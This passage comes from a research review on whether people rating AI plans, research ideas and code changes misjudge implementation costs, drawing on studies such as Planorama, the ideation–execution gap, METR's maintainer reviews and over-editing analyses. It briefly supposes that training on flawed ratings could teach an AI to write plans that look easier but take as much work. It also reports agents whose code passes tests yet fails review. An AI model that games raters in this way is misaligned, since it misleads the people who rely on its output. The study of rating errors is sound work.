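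Some of the maths mistakes were easier to foresee. In one problem, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, and each game includes 4 free throws and 5 two-point baskets. The question is how many three-point baskets she averages per game. One plan works with totals for all 15 games and divides at the end. The other divides first, which gives 23 points a game, then subtracts the 14 points from free throws and two-point baskets, leaving 9 points, or three baskets. Most users preferred to work with totals, perhaps because teachers often recommend adding up before dividing. Only 30% of those who followed that plan got the right answer, compared with 100% for the other. A careful reader could have noticed that working with totals takes more arithmetic with larger numbers, so in this case users probably underestimated work they could have foreseen.

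These explanations are guesses. The researchers already knew which plan had lost when they looked for its flaw, and they didn't check the winning plans for similar flaws. The examples show how a plan can mislead a reader, but not how often each kind of mistake happens.

Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and the agent to follow the least helpful plans. Most failures came from mistakes in carrying out correct steps. For example, one step was to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by the price of each, and a user counted six letters instead of seven. Other failures came from steps that were wrong, ambiguous or skipped. Many careful raters would check that every step of a plan is valid, but this would miss most of these failures.

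The harm from such slips also depends on who follows the plan. The maths plans that most sharply separated strong users from weak ones tended to be longer. This resembles the result for the Kenyan business owners.

### Whether users neglected effort

Both plans for a Planorama question offer the same benefit, a correct answer, but they differ in how long they take and the risk of going wrong along the way. When benefits are equal, the weight on costs can't change which plan comes first. If one plan has a cost of 3 and the other 5, a rater with *w* = 0.3 prefers the first by 0.6, and a rater with *w* = 1 prefers it by 2. Underweighting weakens this preference, but most votes should still go to the lower-cost plan.

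The users were not choosing at random, since GPT-4o agreed with them in two-thirds of pairs. If they were completely indifferent to costs, their choices would match helpfulness only by chance. Their mistakes therefore came mainly from wrong beliefs about the costs, or from features of the text largely unrelated to costs.

One could instead treat a correct answer as the benefit and time as the only cost. Users who neglected costs would then choose accurate plans that take too long. The maths results show the opposite, with the majority's choice matching the faster plan in 61.3% of pairs, clearly above chance, and the more accurate plan in 49.7%. In trivia the figures were 56.3% and 53.0%. The gap between the speed and accuracy figures may be partly an artefact, because users answered most questions correctly and a single mistake could decide which of two plans counted as more accurate. Even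 so, the results give no sign that users ignored the time a plan would take.

Users also favoured short plans. The researchers regressed votes on features of the plans' text. Each extra step went with a shift in the gap between the two plans' vote shares, against the longer plan, of 12 percentage points in maths and 8 in trivia. Users disliked longer steps too. In maths, the number of steps had no detectable relation to how much a plan helped. In trivia, shorter plans helped more, so users' preference was in the right direction. We can't tell from the regression whether they gave length too much weight in trivia, because votes and helpfulness are on different scales.

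Taken together, GPT-4o and the reward models preferred trivia plans with more steps, although those plans helped people less. This preference, the opposite of the users', is the result in this study that looks most like neglect of effort.

Other evidence also suggests that people respond to effort they can see. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared what people said mattered to them with when they wanted AI help with writing. Participants ranked urgency first, but it had almost no relation to their choices. Effort predicted their choices best, with a correlation of 0.597, though this was effort the AI would save them. People may be less alert to effort that an AI's plan would create.

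The number of steps is also a poor guide to the amount of work. The plan with one search for the Auckland Aces was shorter because it combined two searches into one. For the clinic's booking app, "transfer the patient records" would be one step but might take weeks. A rater who cares about effort but judges it by the length of the plan will prefer plans that pack the same work into fewer, harder steps. Training on such ratings could teach an AI to write plans that look easier but take just as much work.

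The users' attention to effort may not carry over to ordinary raters. The users were asked which plan would be quicker, and they knew they would be doing the task themselves. The language models were prompted to write plans with as few steps as possible, so users never had to choose between a modest plan and a sprawling one. However, their choice had no effect on which plan they got, so they had little reason to think hard about it.

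The largest difference is in the costs. No task lasted more than three minutes, and none involved money, upkeep or a risk to anyone. The study gives good evidence that people misjudge plans before trying them, but it could not have detected whether they underweight costs that arise months later.

### Tasks with payments, and longer tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) covers higher-stakes tasks, though only in simulation. In the study, 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, including credit card payments and flight bookings. The agent, which used the older model GPT-3.5, first showed a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, and some could step in while the agent worked.

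The plans for the three riskier tasks all had flaws, yet 79% to 97% of the people who couldn't edit them trusted them, depending on the plan. In one task, the plan put two transactions into a single step, and the agent made only one of them. No attempt at that task succeeded when users couldn't edit the plan, and only about one in eight did when they could. Across all six tasks, the correlation between a plan's quality and people's trust in it was only 0.056.

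People who thought a task was riskier trusted the plan less, with a correlation of −0.293. They seem to have sensed danger in general without being able to find the step that would go wrong. This is more consistent with people missing or underestimating implementation costs than with not caring about them. The evidence is weaker than Planorama's in one respect, because each person judged only one plan and had no other to compare it with.

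The edits also suggest a preference for short plans. Participants used the delete-step button 394 times and the add-step button 183 times. Some of the deleted steps were surely unnecessary. But the three plans that began with a quality score of 5 out of 5 averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing.

A good plan didn't guarantee a good result either. In one travel task, the plan was perfect, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. The agent succeeded about 5% of the time on its own and about 22% when people could intervene.

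Nobody seems to have repeated the Planorama comparison with people on tasks that take hours or days. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), Balepur, Hamada and colleagues argued that AI systems that write research summaries for a particular scientist also need to be tested with real users. The nearest recent work on longer tasks uses AI in place of people. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues had language models plan and carry out tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, while another model scored each plan from 0 to 3.

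Within each combination of planning method and model, the correlation between a plan's score and its success was never above 0.181. Most plans scored close to the maximum, which left little variation in scores to correlate with success. But methods with the same average score could have very different success rates. With DeepSeek-V4, two methods both averaged 2.84, but the agent succeeded 64% of the time when its software had it revise the plan after each step and 48% of the time when the plan was just part of its instructions.

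Agents with the plan in their instructions also strayed from longer plans more often. Depending on the model, they followed the steps in order in 37% to 50% of attempts when the plan had four or five steps, and in 5% to 21% when it had six or seven. If people behave similarly, the users in Planorama had a sensible reason to dislike long plans. A model judged these plans and other models followed them, so the results show only that a plan can look good and still fail when no human rater is involved.

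Money probably explains the lack of longer studies with people. Planorama's user study cost $4,000, and many of its participants worked for course credit. The paid participants earned at least $20 an hour. At that rate, the same number of attempts at plans would cost about $3.5 million if each one took 40 hours. Balepur and colleagues suggest collecting results only for selected cases and using cheaper feedback for the rest.

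## Research ideas scored before and after 100 hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran a much longer test than Planorama, in AI research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, they had 43 researchers each spend about 100 hours carrying out an idea proposed by either an AI or a human expert. Reviewers scored the AI's ideas higher on paper, but that lead was gone once the researchers had done the work. This seems to be mainly because the first reviewers expected the AI's methods to work better than they did. Some evidence suggests that they also neglected implementation costs, but this explains little of the change.

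### The first scores

The ideas came from an earlier experiment in Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). Forty-nine researchers who work on language models each proposed a new prompting method, a way of wording or ordering a model's instructions to improve its answers. An AI agent wrote proposals on the same seven topics, which included maths, coding and social bias. The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to produce 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then expanded the distinct ideas into full proposals and ranked these by comparing them in pairs. The human and AI proposals all followed one template, with a step-by-step plan for the experiments, and a language model put them into the same style.

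Seventy-nine expert reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them, spending about half an hour on each. They rated the AI's top-ranked ideas as more novel than the experts' ideas (5.64 against 4.84). They also rated feasibility, defined as how easily a typical doctoral student could carry out the project in one or two months. The AI's ideas averaged 6.34 and the experts' 6.61, a difference that could easily be chance. So the reviewers estimated something close to implementation cost, and judged the two groups of ideas about equally practical.

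That estimate was almost unrelated to the overall score they gave. The overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with excitement, 0.73 with novelty and only 0.10 with feasibility. (Reviewers in the medical grant competition, by contrast, marked novel proposals down.) In a rough regression based on the published correlations, an extra standard deviation of feasibility goes with only 0.08 standard deviations of overall score, with novelty, excitement and expected effectiveness held constant. The corresponding figures are 0.54 for excitement and 0.22 for expected effectiveness.

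This looks like underweighting, but the review form may explain it. Most of the overall scale was about whether a major AI conference would accept the work, and conferences don't reject papers for having taken a long time, so the reviewers may have answered that question correctly. An AI trained on those overall scores would still learn that feasibility hardly matters.

### The second scores

For the execution study, Si and colleagues randomly assigned each researcher an idea from their preferred topics. Of the 43 completed projects, 24 used the AI's ideas and 19 used the experts'. The researchers had three months and could change experimental details, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Each submitted their code and a four-page paper, and 58 reviewers scored both without knowing whether the idea came from the AI or an expert.

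| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Expert ideas, before | Expert ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness score given before the work was a forecast of whether the method would beat existing ones, and the score given afterwards was a judgment of whether it had. The forecasts for the experts' ideas were right on average, but those for the AI's ideas were much too high.

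The experts' ideas lost 0.63 points overall, so reviewers are probably somewhat stricter with a finished paper than with a proposal. The AI's ideas lost more on every measure. Worse execution doesn't seem to explain the difference, since reviewers gave both groups of projects the same average score for code quality and almost the same for faithfulness to the original idea.

### Why the drop is significant and the final gap is not

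The AI's ideas fell by 1.88 points on effectiveness, and the experts' ideas fell by 0.05. Chance would very rarely produce a 1.83-point difference between the drops (p = 0.003). After the work, the AI's ideas scored 0.66 points lower than the experts' ideas, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.27). Both tests count each idea once. The final gap becomes statistically significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but four or five reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about AI ideas in general.

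Si and colleagues subtract each idea's first score to remove the variation caused by some ideas being much better than others, but this adds the first score's noise to the result instead of removing any. The subtraction would work if ideas with high first scores also tended to have high second scores. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was only 0.17 for the AI's ideas and 0.02 for the experts'.

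A better explanation is that the difference in drops is larger because it adds the AI's early lead of 1.17 points, which was significant by itself, to its final deficit of 0.66. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI's early lead disappeared, but weak evidence that its ideas turned out worse than the experts'.

The low correlations also suggest that reviewers could barely tell which ideas would work, much like the Planorama users with their plans. But with only 24 ideas, the true correlation for the AI's ideas could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.54. Only two to four people reviewed each proposal, and they often disagreed, so the correlations would understate any real ability to predict.

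Part of the drop may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to move back towards the average when measured again. The random assignment happened to include AI ideas with high scores for expected effectiveness and expert ideas with low ones. The AI ideas in the execution study started at an average of 6.00, while those in the full set of proposals averaged 5.48 when the agent had picked them and 5.57 when a researcher had. The expert ideas started at 4.83, compared with 5.10 in the full set.

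If those differences were due to luck, a second panel reading the same proposals would have scored the AI's ideas about half a point lower and the experts' about a quarter of a point higher, even if no one had carried out the projects. That would account for 0.7 to 0.8 of the 1.83 points. The remainder, a little over 1 point, is close to the smallest difference that 43 projects can distinguish from chance. The study had no such second panel, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from execution.

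The AI's ideas had also been selected from a large pool, unlike the experts'. The agent kept the ideas that looked best to it, which favours ideas that look better than they are. RLHF has the same weakness, so an effect of this kind would be relevant to raters. The effect was probably small here, at least for the ideas the agent picked. When Si and colleagues tested the agent's ranking method on the proposals that reviewers had scored highest and lowest, it sorted 53% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

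### Costs that the first reviewers missed

Si and colleagues compared the written comments from before and after the work and found that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked high resource requirements, along with problems such as missing comparisons. One AI idea, Adaptive Contextual Pruning, was a way to remove irrelevant material from the text a model reads. A reviewer of the finished project called it "very computationally expensive".

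The first reviewers were told to assume abundant access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so a method that calls a model many times would have looked free to them. Some did notice other costs. One pointed out that a project would have to fine-tune a 176-billion-parameter model, which takes a lot of hardware.

The clearest example of a neglected cost is an AI idea called Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting. The proposal called for cultural experts and native speakers of different languages to rate the model's outputs. This human evaluation was one of the main reasons for the idea's high excitement scores, and one reviewer wrote that it "could be a major contribution". The researcher who carried out the idea had a language model do the rating instead, to save money and time. A later reviewer then criticised the project for lacking human evaluation.

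Anyone who read the proposal could see that someone would have to recruit and pay these people. The reviewer may have underestimated the work or given it little weight because someone else would do it. But the excitement question was about how influential the idea would be *if* someone carried it out in full, so it was reasonable to ignore the cost. The example shows how a plan can be rated higher because of an expensive part that nobody will pay for, but it doesn't show that the reviewer would have chosen this idea over a cheaper one after considering both costs.

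The researchers replaced human evaluation with automatic evaluation in six of the 24 AI projects and in none of the 19 expert projects. If the source of an idea made no difference, all six would come from the AI group only about 2% of the time. Both the agent and the experts had instructions to keep their ideas feasible, and the experts were evidently better at it. The reviewers had given the two groups only slightly different feasibility scores, so they may have missed this.

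Other costs were harder to see. One AI proposal called for a dataset that doesn't exist. One researcher found an idea so vague that they had to invent parts of the method, and Si and colleagues stopped that project. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tested whether 13 language models could find gaps in research ideas that would prevent someone from implementing them as intended. The best model found 9.6% of the gaps in real examples, but when told what the gap was, it took a suitable step to clarify it 80.6% of the time. Human reviewers may do better, since those in the first study often complained that the AI's ideas were vague about implementation.

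### Why overestimated benefits explain more

Removing the six projects that lost their human evaluation slightly increased the difference between the drops in effectiveness, from 1.83 to 1.87. If neglected costs had caused the drop, the difference should have shrunk. The published averages imply that those six ideas fell about 1.5 points on excitement, while the other AI ideas fell about 1.8. Six projects are too few to establish much, but they don't show that the ideas with the most unrealistic budgets fell furthest.

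The AI's ideas also took less time to carry out, averaging 93.7 hours against 112.6 for the experts' ideas. This appears to be evidence that the AI's proposals did not involve more hidden work. However, the hours exclude work that researchers avoided by changing the plan, such as recruiting native speakers. The people who carried out the AI's ideas were somewhat more familiar with their topics (3.4 against 2.9 on a five-point scale), which could have made them faster. Of the 66 people who began a project, 23 never finished. All but the researcher with the vague idea gave personal reasons, but if heavy workloads contributed, the averages leave out some of the most time-consuming projects.

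A better test would compare each proposal's feasibility score with the hours it took to carry out. Si and colleagues compared only novelty, excitement, effectiveness and the overall score, because the second review form had no question about feasibility. They also paid the researchers by the hour and covered their computing costs. A method could therefore take twice as long as the reviewers expected and still get the top scores, so the study couldn't have detected most underweighting of implementation costs.

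Many of the benefits the study measured were smaller than expected. A reviewer of a finished AI project, Empathetic Cascading Networks, noted that it was not much better than prompting the model to be empathetic. The first reviewers had no results to look at and had often scored ideas on the assumption that they would work. One said that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but might not make a paper at all if they didn't.

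A fifth explanation for the choice between the two clinic plans is that the rater overestimates the benefit. Suppose a rater counts every dollar of cost but expects the booking app to bring in $14,000 instead of $10,000. The app then scores 14 − 8 = 6, the text reminders score 5, and the rater picks the app 73% of the time. This rater would estimate the cost correctly and still choose the app when paying for it, which is the same pattern expected from underweighting. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by also asking what benefit the rater expects, or by changing the figures in the plan, since this rater reacts as strongly to an extra $1,000 of cost as to an extra $1,000 of benefit.

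Underweighting a plan's costs and overestimating its benefits are errors that need different corrections. A list of costs would not help a rater who already knows them but expects too much from the plan. Si and colleagues propose models that learn from past research results to predict which ideas will work, which would mainly correct estimates of the benefits.

### Later studies with newer models

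The AI ideas in both studies came from a 2024 model, and later studies have tested much newer ones. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), AI systems and 24 human experts designed experiments for set research tasks. Both groups had the same coding agent to run their experiments and the same limit on computing. The test measures how efficiently an AI's experiments reach an expert's score, so performance depends on research results rather than on how a proposal reads.

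Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested how well AI systems judge their own proposals in advance. Six models read recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments. They forecast whether each experiment would meet a target they had set for it, and ranked their proposals. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415, including the ones ranked last, which people rarely try.

The forecasts were better than assuming that every experiment had the average chance of success. Four of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, were too optimistic, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 were too pessimistic. In 38% of cases, a model's first choice was the experiment that AI auditors later valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the model wrote first was the auditors' top choice about as often as the model's own first choice was.

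This study suggests that how much raters overestimate an AI idea may depend on which model wrote the proposal, if raters partly believe the forecasts they read. It can't show whether people still overestimate AI ideas, because no human rated anything in it.

The work was also far cheaper than in the earlier study. The coding agents took a median of 12 minutes to implement an experiment, and a set of five cost between $15 and $24 on average, including the cost of proposing them. The experiments were deliberately small, but for research of this kind, neglecting implementation costs now does less harm. However, experiments from the two Claude models used more than twice as much processor time as those from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and the auditors' ratings of research value did not include this difference.

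*rTaste* used a separate agent to write the code so that a weak model's poor coding would not count against its ideas. *Scientist World* (2026) similarly used GPT-5.6 Sol to implement every idea. Over ten papers, a model's ideas scored higher on average after extra training than before. So training can improve the ideas themselves, although ten papers is a small sample.

Several recent studies had reviewers judge proposals that nobody had carried out. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI proposals scored 11 points below published papers overall in blind review. The gap in execution scores was 8 points when the proposal matched an idea that human researchers had come up with too, and 15 points when it didn't. Reviewers can thus be critical of how an idea would be carried out even when they see only a proposal. However, the comparison disadvantages the AI proposals, because published papers describe work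 that has already succeeded.

Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, in *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, asked four physicists to score 32 one-page project plans. Half of the scoring criteria covered resources, feasibility, timelines and risk. Plans from mid-2025 AI models averaged 3.51 out of 5, and plans from human researchers averaged 3.52. The reviewers did not show the preference for AI ideas that Si and colleagues had found. This may be because the criteria drew attention to practical matters, but the field, models and reviewers also differed. Without results from the plans, nobody knows whether they deserved equal scores.

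It might help raters to know that an idea has held up when someone tried it, but they can't always tell this from the text. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, paired ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge reading only the text rated the untested version higher in 10 of the 26 pairs, and access to related literature did not prevent this.

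Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tested AI ideas for training language models without using raters. Their software turned the ideas into code, ran the experiments and measured the results. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented its own ideas for improving a model's mathematical reasoning, 84% of them produced a valid result, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. How hard an idea is to implement therefore depends partly on who implements it, which a rater often doesn't know.

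Results from earlier attempts helped the AI find better ideas. On the mathematical reasoning task, it raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's result in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. On a second task, it cut the time to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes, although human experts had reached 2.1 minutes.

Si and colleagues also used the results as a reward to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to propose ideas. Its average idea improved, but its best ideas did not, because the model settled on a few that were easy to implement. An ambitious idea probably had a higher risk of failing to run and receiving no reward. The model therefore avoided difficult ideas, including any that would have been worth the work, which is the opposite of what underweighting implementation costs would produce.

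## Code reviewers and the upkeep of AI-written changes

An AI coding agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that reviewers merge into the project or reject. Many reviewers are maintainers, the programmers who keep the project working, so they have good reason to care whether code is easy to maintain. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, nevertheless conclude that reviewers overlook the maintenance cost of AI-written code. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard set of tests. METR's evidence is stronger because it recorded reviewers' decisions, while *More Code, Less Reuse* measured the tone of their comments.

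### Duplicated functions and friendly comments

Huang and colleagues measured how often agents write new code for something a project's existing code already does. Suppose the clinic's software contains a function that puts phone numbers into a standard format, and an agent adding text-message reminders writes its own version. The reminders work and the tests pass. A year later, the format of local numbers changes, and a developer corrects the original function without knowing about the copy. The reminders then fail until someone finds the cause. Huang and colleagues cite *Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens and others, 2009) as evidence that such inconsistent updates are a major source of bugs.

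Tools that search for copied text miss many of these duplicates, since two functions can do the same job in different words. The researchers therefore used a model that turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes get vectors pointing in similar directions. For each pull request, they collected the functions that the project already had and the functions that the change added, ignoring any that the author had only moved or renamed. They then calculated a redundancy score:

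$$\text{score} = \max_{f \,\in\, \text{new}} \; \max_{g \,\in\, \text{existing}} \; \cos\big(\mathbf{v}(f), \mathbf{v}(g)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. The inner maximum finds the existing function that most resembles each new one. The outer maximum keeps only the highest of these similarities, because one duplicated core function can cause trouble even if the rest of the change is fine. If a change adds three functions whose closest matches are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, its score is 0.9.

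In 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source project, the average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. Simpler measures, such as lines added and code complexity, hardly differed between the two.

The score is only a rough guide to future work. An average of 0.287 doesn't mean that 29% of the code is redundant, and the researchers set no threshold for counting two functions as duplicates. A change that adds more functions has more chances of a match, so agents could score higher just by adding more functions at a time. CrewAI may also not be typical of other projects.

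The researchers used a program to sort reviewers' comments from a wider set of 3,858 pull requests into six emotions and a neutral category. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's changes showed more anger, disgust, fear and surprise. Huang and colleagues infer that AI-written code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant, so duplicates build up unnoticed. They suggest that RLHF may be partly responsible, since it rewards code that seems helpful.

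The data don't show that reviewers missed duplicates, because the researchers didn't compare comments on changes that contained duplicates with comments on changes that didn't. A careful reviewer who found a duplicate would write something like "We already have a function for this", which is a neutral comment. The emotion program was trained on general English and may misread technical discussion. A reviewer may also reject a change politely.

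Reviewers may write differently when they think an AI is the author. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience. Of the 195 who gave a substantive answer about how they communicate, 28% said they were more direct or taught less when reviewing AI-written changes. One called these reviews "purely transactional". An emotion classifier would probably label such a review as neutral even if the reviewer was unhappy with the code. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study by Haider and Zimmermann of 3,177 agent-written pull requests. Reviewers in that study frequently raised documentation, code style and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), so at least some reviewers do notice upkeep.

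### Changes that passed the tests but failed review

METR asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 AI-written changes and say whether they would merge them. Five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, in which an automated grader runs tests on each proposed fix. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes an AI had written, so a general distrust of AI probably doesn't explain the rejections, although some maintainers may have guessed from the style.

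Reviewers often disagree, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. The models' merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their automated grader scores after this adjustment, and 34.9 points below without it.

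Together, the two gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of problems and the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's margin of error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With only 47 human-written changes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points, large even at the low end.

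Only some of the rejections were about upkeep. The maintainers gave one main reason for each: the change didn't properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's standards. The first two are bugs that the tests missed, while the complaints about quality are mainly about maintainability. These complaints became more important as the models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely rose, but many attempts that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

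METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after feedback. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automated checks their projects normally run, and the problems were old ones whose human solutions they may have recognised.

The setting may also have made the maintainers pay more attention to upkeep than usual. The review form listed code quality as a reason for rejection, and the maintainers could earn a bonus if their peers judged their reviews good.

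Evidence from everyday reviewing is more mixed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines pull requests meant to speed up software. Projects merged 41% of the fixes by AI agents and 80% of those by humans. Small fixes that removed code were more likely to be merged than fixes that added large new mechanisms, as one would expect if reviewers care about upkeep. However, when the researchers measured 30 merged fixes, 9 produced no significant speed-up or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown that the fix worked. These reviewers seem to have overestimated the benefit, like the reviewers who expected too much from AI research ideas.

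### Expertise, knowledge of the project, or a stake in the result

METR's maintainers differ from ordinary raters in at least three ways that could explain why they objected to code that passed its tests. They are expert programmers, they know the project, and they are used to maintaining the code they accept. METR had no comparison group of outside experts, so its results alone can't separate these explanations.

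Some evidence suggests that general reviewing experience doesn't explain why reviewers are more cautious about AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how willing they would be to accept various changes without further explanation, assuming that all automated checks had passed. For refactoring, 52.3% were willing when a person had written the change and 19.7% when an AI had. For documentation, the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. This extra caution had almost no relation to how long people had been reviewing code (a correlation of 0.05). Experienced reviewers may still find more flaws, even if they are about as cautious as other reviewers. The survey may also overstate the gaps, because the question about AI always came second and put more emphasis on the need for an explanation.

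Knowledge of the project probably matters more for duplicated code. A reviewer usually sees only the lines that a change adds or removes, and the function that the clinic's agent duplicated is elsewhere in the software. Even a skilled outsider can't see the duplication from those lines alone, but a maintainer may remember the function. In the survey, 38% of the substantive answers about communication mentioned having to work out the purpose or context that an AI-written change left unexplained.

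Recording what a maintainer knows so that others can use it takes a lot of time. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark in which more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from their own projects, with criteria for whether they would merge a solution. They spent over 40 hours on each task. Cognition sells a coding agent, but the time required may explain why a typical rating task doesn't include a maintainer's knowledge.

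Reviewers' stake in the code is the explanation most relevant to whether raters underweight implementation costs, and the survey offers some support for it. Before reviewing an AI-written change, 41.8% of respondents look for evidence that a known person will maintain the code. About half postpone or skip very large changes that the contributor hasn't divided into parts. One respondent complained about code that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work a contributor leaves to the reviewer, which includes explaining the change, checking it and taking responsibility for it. Since AI-written pull requests became common, 77.8% of respondents have also had more pull requests to review, so time spent on a poor one leaves less for other work.

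These are self-reports, and the questions drew attention to low-effort AI submissions. METR's maintainers, by contrast, had no direct stake. The merges were hypothetical, and the changes went into private copies of old versions of the projects, so nobody would have to maintain them. The maintainers still objected to poor quality, perhaps because years of dealing with its consequences had made this a habit, or perhaps because they were applying the project's rules as METR had asked.

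A paid annotator who compares two programs for a reward model may have the expertise, but usually doesn't know the rest of the project and won't have to repair the code. Researchers could test which of these differences matters by giving the same changes to the project's maintainers and to equally experienced outsiders, and telling half of each group that they would have to build on the changes they accept. None of these studies did this. Until one does, METR's result is best seen as evidence of what well-placed reviewers can notice, rather than what raters usually notice.

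### Whether AI-written code takes more work later

The maintainers are right to be strict only if the flaws they object to create extra work later. If wordy or unconventional code is just as easy to extend, they may be giving upkeep too much weight.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the maintainability of code written with AI assistance, using 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. In the first phase, some participants added a feature to a Java web application with AI assistance and others did so without it. In the second phase, 75 other developers, who had not written any of this code, were each randomly assigned one of the solutions and had to extend it without AI.

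The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI assistance and 173 minutes for code written without it. Times varied so much that chance could easily produce this difference (p = 0.56), and the plausible range runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the AI-assisted code. Automated measures of code quality didn't differ clearly either. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large effect but only a 17% chance of detecting a small one, so it is evidence against a dramatic increase in upkeep but not against a modest one.

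Borg and colleagues used only first-phase solutions that passed their tests. They collected their data in late 2024 and early 2025, when developers mostly used AI to complete lines or answer questions. A person had therefore shaped most of the code, whereas today's agents can write an entire change themselves.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracks AI agents' changes in real projects, using 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and a 90-day follow-up after each merge. Developers later reversed 11.5% of the human-written changes, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were close to the human rate. Relative to its size, no agent's code needed measurably more follow-up work than human code.

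This is evidence against Huang's account of reviewers. If reviewers had been overlooking serious problems in the AI-written code they accepted, more of those problems should have appeared after merging. But agents may have received easier tasks, and 90 days is a short time for a duplicated function to cause a bug.

The measure of follow-up work also favours long changes, because it divides the number of later edits to a change's main file by the number of lines in the change. Claude Code had a median of 0.5 later edits per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for people, but its typical change was 495 lines long and the typical human change was 52. Both rates work out at between two and three later edits per change. An agent that used five times as many lines as necessary would score five times better if the number of later edits stayed the same.

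In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had newer agents maintain their own code. They took 100 sequences of three real tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later task twice, once starting from the code that human developers had written for the earlier tasks and once from its own earlier changes. The task, agent and tests were the same both times.

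Across 1,996 such pairs, agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. The gap was 14 points if all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. The main cause was old bugs. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed earlier tests, and the agents, which couldn't see those tests, sometimes reused the faulty logic in that code. When the agent's earlier code had passed every test and the next task was still unsolved, agents did 2.7 points better with their own code, a difference that could be chance.

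The agents were therefore held back by earlier code that didn't work, not by code that was unpleasant to build on. This suggests METR's maintainers were right to worry about bugs the tests had missed, but it doesn't settle whether their complaints about quality justified a rejection. A wordy function that would slow a person down may not hinder an agent. The sequences were also short, and the typical human solution changed only 17 lines, so duplicated code had little time to build up.

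*SlopCodeBench* (2026) looks for that slower decline by having agents extend their own code repeatedly. It tracks the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, and how much of the complexity is concentrated in already complicated functions. Agents tend to add new logic to existing functions instead of spreading it across smaller ones, and this would make the existing functions harder for a person to follow.

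Agents also make some edits that a task doesn't need. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examines 6,724 agent-written changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified and counts 2,717 unneeded edits, or about four for every ten changes. In a simulation of automatic cleanup, software undid each edit that the agent's own tests didn't seem to require. It removed 70% of the unneeded edits, but over 40% of the edits it removed were needed, and about one change in eight no longer worked. If tests can't reliably identify unneeded edits, someone who relies on tests to judge a change will probably miss them.

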